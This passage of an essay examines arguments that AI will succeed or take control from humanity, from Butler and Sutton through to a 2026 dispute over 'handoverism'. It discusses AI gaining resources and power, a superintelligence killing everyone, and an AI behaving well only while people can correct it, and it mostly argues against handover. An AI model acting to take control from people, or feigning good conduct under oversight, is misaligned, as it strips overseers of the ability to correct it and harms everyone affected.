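The historical claim is true if present AI systems count as intelligent, and most people in the debate accept it. The predictive claim isn't true yet, because people still supply most of the important ideas, even in AI research. It could come true without people losing control. Architects design most large buildings, but their clients decide what to build. Similarly, AI systems might do all the world's designing while people decide what to make.

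### From Butler to Sutton

In 1860 the American botanist Asa Gray compared boats to living species, because less suitable kinds of boat slowly go out of use and become extinct. *Babbage Meets Darwin* suggests that this may be the first published comparison between biological and technological evolution. Samuel Butler took the comparison much further in *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a letter printed in a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand.

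Butler wrote that plants had developed from minerals, that animals had followed plants, and that machines were now forming a fourth kingdom. People keep the machines that serve them, so human choice acts on machines as natural selection acts on animals. He compared the small bump under the bowl of a tobacco pipe to an organ that has lost its use, because the bump was once a broad, flat base that kept the hot pipe from marking the table.

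Butler predicted that machines would become supreme and that we would be to them what horses and dogs are to us. They would treat us kindly because they would need us to breed and repair them. He then called for the destruction of every machine. The letter is at least half a joke, but it shows that someone can make the prediction and reject the moral claim.

Later writers drew the boundaries differently. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described a "genetic takeover", in which culture, and then intelligent machines, do what DNA used to do. He took the phrase from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who thought life might have begun with clay crystals that DNA later replaced. In 1993, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. His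 idea of superhuman intelligence included people with improved brains or close links to computers.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), divides the history of the universe into six epochs according to where information is stored. The physicist Max Tegmark uses three stages in *Life 3.0* (2017), based on what living things can redesign. James Lovelock, who proposed that life helps to regulate the Earth, bases his stages in *Novacene* (2019) on what living things do with sunlight.

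Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, set out his own scheme in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and in *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), a talk published by the Canadian research institute Amii.

| Author | Stages | What changes at each boundary | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler | Mineral, vegetable, animal, mechanical | Life develops from minerals, animals follow plants, and human choice then produces machines | They become domestic animals |
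| Moravec | Genes, culture, intelligent machines | Learning takes over work from genes, and machines then carry culture on without human bodies | Some move their minds into machines |
| Vinge | Animals, humans, superhuman minds | Humans test ideas in their heads instead of waiting for selection, and superhuman minds do this far faster | They lose their dominance, and perhaps die out |
| Kurzweil | Six epochs | Information moves from atoms to DNA, brains and technology. People then merge with technology, and intelligence spreads through the universe | They merge with their technology |
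| Tegmark | Life 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 | Life 2.0 can redesign its knowledge and skills by learning, and Life 3.0 can also redesign its body | It depends on what people choose |
| Lovelock | Photosynthesis, Anthropocene, Novacene | Life captures sunlight, people burn coal to do work, and electronic beings turn sunlight into information | They survive, at least at first |
| Sutton | Dust, stars, replicators, design | Dust forms stars, planets around stars give rise to life, and living things design intelligence | AI or augmented humans succeed them |

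Sutton's distinction between replication and design is the most relevant to recursive self-improvement. Parents can make intelligent children without understanding how intelligence works, but he thinks designers will understand the intelligence they build and so be able to change it faster and in more ways. Eventually AI systems would design other AI systems, and replication might stop altogether.

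Present AI doesn't fit the idea of designed intelligence well, because nobody fully understands the weights of a trained model and developers make many copies of each model. Even if AI systems designed all their successors, some lines would leave more successors than others, so selection could continue.

### Is there a ceiling at the human level?

Yudkowsky expects AI to pass the human level because he thinks humans were just the first species to cross the threshold for rapid cultural growth. Anyone who asks about intelligence must belong to a species that has crossed it, and the first such species will probably be only just past it. So we can infer very little about how smart a species, or a machine, could be from the fact that humans are the smartest species we know of.

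He adds that *Homo sapiens* has existed for a short time compared with *Homo erectus*, so there is no sign that evolution had reached a limit. Even if our species had stagnated for ages, the limit might apply only to natural selection working on neurons. It would be a strange coincidence if programmers working on transistors met a limit at exactly the same level.

Yudkowsky also rejects the human-centred view that our ancestors were evolving towards us. In his account, they were evolving in some direction, and the species that resulted called itself humanity. He concludes that AI could remain well below or well above the human level, but wouldn't stay close to it for long.

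The argument is convincing on its main point, but AI could stay near the human level for a reason other than coincidence. Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, so they might run out of things to learn once they know what people know. That would make a pause near our level less surprising than Yudkowsky thought. But an AI can also learn from experiments, games and mathematical proofs, so our level wouldn't be a permanent limit. In a 2026 essay, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, points out that AI systems have begun to make progress on problems that people had failed to solve for decades or longer.

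The first animals to cross a threshold are unlikely to be the best possible, but the history of flight shows that others may not surpass them soon or replace them. Insects were the first animals to fly, at least 320 million years ago, and they weren't the best possible fliers, since a falcon is much faster. But the next animals to fly, the pterosaurs, appeared about 100 million years later, and insects are still by far the most numerous fliers.

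People are trying to build AI, unlike pterosaurs, so there is more reason to expect it soon. But that reason comes from AI research, not from the place of humans in evolution. Concluding that humans will be replaced, and not only surpassed, requires further premises about who controls the AI, what its goals are and whether it needs the same land and energy as people.

Ball's essay *The Silent Consensus*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes one way to fill this gap. Suppose a company's AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts and run its factories better than people could, even with AI's help. Its human managers only slow it down, so they have a strong reason to step back. If managers at every company do so, people lose control of the economy without any AI rebelling or anyone wanting that result.

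### Sutton's argument for succession

Sutton told Patel that succession to "digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable, for four reasons:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

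Patel accepted all four claims. They are plausible, but "inevitable" is too strong. If each had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be about 66%.

The last one is the weakest. It fits the comparison between humans and chimpanzees, but among people, the cleverest rarely run the government or own the most land. Laws, inheritance, armies and alliances also affect who holds power. A large enough gap in intelligence might outweigh these factors, and AI systems could also gain power because their owners give it to them.

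Sutton's conclusion also includes augmented humans. Amii's description of his 2022 keynote, *Richard Sutton's AI Week Keynote*, likewise gives the goal as understanding intelligence well enough to "create (or become)" more intelligent beings. Succession would be very different if people became those beings than if people disappeared.

### Objections to ladders of progress

All the schemes in the table arrange history as a series of upward steps. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould spent much of his career arguing that evolution has no such direction. In *Full House* (1996), he compared it to a drunkard who staggers along a pavement with a wall on one side. The drunkard can't go through the wall, so random steps tend to take him away from it.

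Suppose a million people start at the wall, and each step is equally likely to take them towards it or away from it, except that anyone at the wall has to step away. After 100 steps they are about 8 steps from the wall on average, and after 10,000 steps about 80. By then the farthest person will typically be about 500 steps away, even though nobody was trying to leave the wall. The pavement will still be most crowded near the wall.

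In Gould's comparison, the wall is the simplest possible form of life. Life began there, so it could only spread towards greater complexity, and the maximum complexity would tend to rise even if evolution never favoured complex forms. Most living things are still bacteria, so a history of life that progresses from bacteria to humans follows only the lineage that became most complex and leaves out most of life.

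This is a good objection to the idea that evolution was leading up to humans or AI. It is a much weaker objection to the predictive claim, because AI developers are deliberately moving away from the wall of minimal complexity. Gould himself accepted that human culture could have a direction, since people can pass on what they learn and combine ideas from different traditions.

The boundaries are also open to doubt, because every author chose them after the fact. If history really divided at these points, we would expect the schemes to agree more. Kurzweil and Tegmark each include writing in a stage, while Lovelock begins his second stage with a steam engine in 1712.

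Choosing milestones from memory can also make history appear to accelerate. Suppose a historian lists the most important events of the past 10,000 years and, like most people, knows much more about recent times. The list might include events from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, so history seems to speed up towards the present. A historian who made such a list in 1500 would have seen history speeding up towards 1500.

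Kurzweil tried to avoid this by combining 15 lists of major events, most of which other people had made for other purposes. That addresses the suspicion that he picked events to suit his theory, but the people who made the lists all lived recently too. The acceleration in human population and production is better supported because it is based on counts and estimates of the same quantity at different times.

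Older forms of life also usually persist when a new one arrives. Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated in 2018 that bacteria contain about 70 billion tonnes of carbon, all animals together about 2 billion, and humans 0.06 billion. Bacteria outweigh humans by more than a thousand to one, even though complex cells appeared well over a billion years ago. By this measure, a transitional stage can persist after the next one arrives.

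This is only partly reassuring, because bacteria can live in many places where animals can't compete with them. Wild mammals are a better comparison, since they need the same land as people and their livestock. By the same estimates, wild mammals make up only about 4% of the weight of all mammals, and humans and livestock make up the rest. In this comparison, humans living under Butler's machines would presumably correspond to the livestock.

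### Could humans redesign themselves?

The philosopher David Pearce agrees that design will take over from blind evolution, but expects people to redesign themselves. In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), he argues that humans will rewrite their own genes, and that each generation will be better at rewriting the next. This would be recursive self-improvement in living brains. It would also be strong self-improvement in Yudkowsky's sense, since the brain doing the improving would change. Pearce doesn't expect digital computers to replace people, because he thinks they can't have unified conscious experiences like ours.

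Pearce's proposal shows that humans could move from evolution to design without being replaced by machines. Its weakness is that human generations are long. If each generation were 20% better at genetic engineering than the last, people would need four generations, or about a century, to double their ability. An AI system that improved by 20% every six months would do it in two years. Gene therapy in adults could shorten the human cycle, but doctors would still need years to find out whether a change to the brain was safe. The future Pearce proposes therefore seems likely only if AI progress slows down, people limit it, or AI does much of the genetic research.

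In 2017, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, argued for merging with machines. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* quotes his prediction that humans "will be the first species ever to design our own descendants". He wrote that people could either create digital intelligence and then fade away, or work out how to merge with it. The article objects that the tech billionaires would never let most people join them, and that a person who existed only as software would be different enough from us to count as a new species. If so, a complete merger could also replace humans.

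In 2025, the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg asked whether humans and AI could join in a different way, by becoming a single unit of evolution. (Rainey's laboratory evolved the bacteria that became better at switching between two forms.) This would resemble one of the major transitions in evolution, such as the origin of many-celled organisms. Nobody would have to plan it, and the AI wouldn't need to be conscious.

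The proposal is useful because we can say what would count as evidence for it. Selection would have to act on combinations of people and AI, and those combinations would have to pass on their differences together. This hardly happens now. A child doesn't inherit a parent's AI model, and a company's next model doesn't depend on which families used the last one. It could begin if, for example, parents handed down AI systems that affected how many children their descendants had.

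Joining a larger unit can also mean losing independence. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria. Ours have kept only 37 genes, while the gut bacterium *E. coli* has more than 4,000. Mitochondria are widespread, but none can live alone. A joint unit of humans and AI could likewise keep humanity alive while leaving people little control over their lives.

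### Does "comes next" mean "ought to come next"?

In the abstract for a talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton moves from the predictive claim to the moral one in a single sentence. He writes that we can see AI as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe, in which case people should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a fact about what will happen supports a conclusion about what should happen only when combined with a moral premise. For example, the Sun will probably make the Earth too hot for most life in about a billion years. That is also a step in the development of the universe, but it gives nobody a reason to be proud.

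One could read Sutton as saying only that it is better to face the unavoidable bravely than to waste one's life resenting it. That is sensible advice when something really is unavoidable. But Sutton also told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly. If so, people still have something to decide, and which kind of AI they build matters more than how they feel about AI in general.

Patel similarly argued that somebody in Russia in the 1900s might have agreed that the tsar had to go, but would have been wise to ask what would replace him before joining a revolution. Calling AI systems our offspring doesn't settle whether we should give them power either. Future humans will be our offspring, but we would be very worried about giving them power if we knew that they would be Nazis.

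Sutton replied that most people have little control over the world as it is, and that humans shouldn't feel entitled to have the future go their way just because they were here first. He also asked whether there are any universal values to teach. Patel doubted it, but thought parents could still raise children to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton then suggested that any change should be voluntary. This concession is important because billions of people who would refuse to hand over the future have never had a chance to say so.

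Ginevra Davis's essay in Arena Magazine, *The Silicon Man* (2026), uses the idea of purpose to supply the missing moral premise. She takes up Elon Musk's comparison of humanity to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. If the comparison is right, she writes, humans exist in order to create a superintelligence. But a bootloader has a purpose only because a programmer wrote it for one. Natural selection has no foresight, so it can't have produced humans in order to build AI.

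Musk's prediction that humanity may be a bootloader for superintelligence has barely changed since 2014, but his attitude to it has. In 2014 he hoped that humanity was not merely a bootloader, and in 2025 he wrote that it increasingly appeared to be one. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes him describing the spread of superintelligence to the stars as "a great success condition" for such a bootloader.

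In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson argues that AI systems are literally our descendants. He says that in the general theory of natural selection, a descendant is anything similar to us that we cause to exist and that tends to cause more things like itself. Genes are only one way to pass on similarity, and AI systems inherit much of our culture. Evolved creatures tend to indulge their descendants even when those descendants differ from them, so he thinks we should indulge AI.

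Hanson's definition is reasonable but very broad. He accepts that a novel is a descendant of its author, and that even a pebble kicked into another pebble produces a kind of descendant. Being a descendant therefore can't be enough to earn our support, so he adds tests. The most deserving descendants inherit more from us, need our help more, are more likely to spread, and do less harm to our other descendants. The last test could rule out the kind of AI that people fear, since our children are our descendants too. A reader objected that people love particular people and humanity in general, not descendants as such.

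The philosopher Derek Shiller makes the most direct moral argument for replacement in a 2017 paper. He argues that if we could create artificial beings with much better lives than ours, at a fairly small sacrifice to ourselves, we would have a strong reason to let them have the planet's resources, even though this would end our species. The argument depends on whether artificial beings would have lives that could go well at all, and on the view that more happiness in the world can make up for the loss of everyone who would otherwise have lived. It doesn't depend on evolution or on replacement being inevitable.

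### Conditions for a successor

The first of those questions is decisive for many people who are open to succession. Daniel Faggella, a writer and entrepreneur who promotes the idea of a "worthy successor", thinks an AI should take over only if it is conscious and can keep developing new abilities and forms of value. Patel's conditions are about character, such as honesty and a refusal to do harm. The two kinds of condition are independent, since an AI could be conscious but cruel, or behave well without feeling anything.

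It is hard to check whether an AI is conscious or would reliably behave well. There is no agreed test for consciousness in a machine, and a model trained on human writing will produce convincing descriptions of feelings whether or not it has any. Good behaviour is easier to observe, but an AI might behave well only while people are able to correct it.

Waiting is safer because replacing humanity by mistake could be permanent, whereas people could end a mistaken delay once they learned more. If a worthy successor would flourish for 100 million years, a century spent making sure it was worthy would take up a millionth of that time. The risk that a worse AI could take over during the delay is a reason to stop that AI, not to skip the checks.

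Yudkowsky's views show how much the factual and moral claims can differ. In 2002 he wanted people to build minds far beyond our own, because he believed civilisation would benefit from them and might not survive without them. He also said that a world containing only *Homo sapiens* wasn't necessarily the happiest one. By 2009 he argued that a future not shaped by a detailed inheritance from human values would contain almost nothing of worth. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.

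He therefore rejects the succession he expects from present methods, though not because the successor would be a machine. His earlier argument that intelligence can exceed the human level makes the danger greater, because a hostile AI limited to that level would be much easier to stop.

### The argument over handover in 2026

Teslo distinguishes successionism, which welcomes the end of humanity, from "handoverism", in which people survive but an AI directs their future. She found successionism rare in San Francisco but handoverism alarmingly common. One person at a leading AI company told her that he didn't prefer handover but could see no other outcome once superintelligence existed.

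Teslo quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who says that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, meaning that it shared the right goals, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. Teslo asks how anyone could be sure the AI was benevolent, and when most of humanity would have consented to this.

Ball rejects handing control to a machine, even a kind and wise one. He describes a "silent consensus" that people will lose their leading role, and stresses that many who believe this don't think it is good. He expects that people won't be cleverer than machines, but argues that they should still make their own decisions, just as a citizen keeps that right when a neighbour has better judgement. This is a strong argument for a right to run one's own life, but it less clearly supports a human right to control everything else, especially if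 some AI systems turn out to be conscious and have lives of their own.

The dispute became public in November 2026. According to unnamed sources cited by Mills (2026) in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, some Anthropic employees believed that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The main argument she reports is that once an AI demonstrably prevents disasters better than any person, keeping human control becomes irrational, just as it would be irrational to keep driving if self-driving cars were much safer.

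The analogy works for tasks with an agreed goal. Nearly everyone wants fewer car crashes, so people can compare drivers by counting their crashes. But people disagree about how much freedom to give up for safety, or how to divide wealth, and statistics like these can't settle those disagreements. An AI could be better than humans at reaching any goal without having the right to choose which goals they pursue.

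Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the report the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, his main reason was that the case against autocracy applies equally to government by AI, even if the AI were more efficient. He distinguished governing from doing particular jobs, such as designing a cancer drug. Mills also reports his earlier comment that people would want to turn over "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI.

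Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a handover of society to AI. Altman said he wanted people to have "agency over the future", and had written in May that OpenAI wanted to build tools to augment people, not entities to replace them. Musk, by contrast, repeated his old view that people will become like pet Labradors, which is close to Butler's 1863 prediction.

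Saying that people should stay in control doesn't explain how they would. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks AI companies know that handing control to AI is unpopular but have no better plan. Except for not building superintelligent AI, the alternatives he has seen strike him as unstable or worse.

Amodei's post proposes limiting how autonomously AI builds the next generation of AI. He wrote that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build a series of frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding. Such a limit would also have to bind rival companies and countries, but Sutton's first premise is that nobody can impose one.
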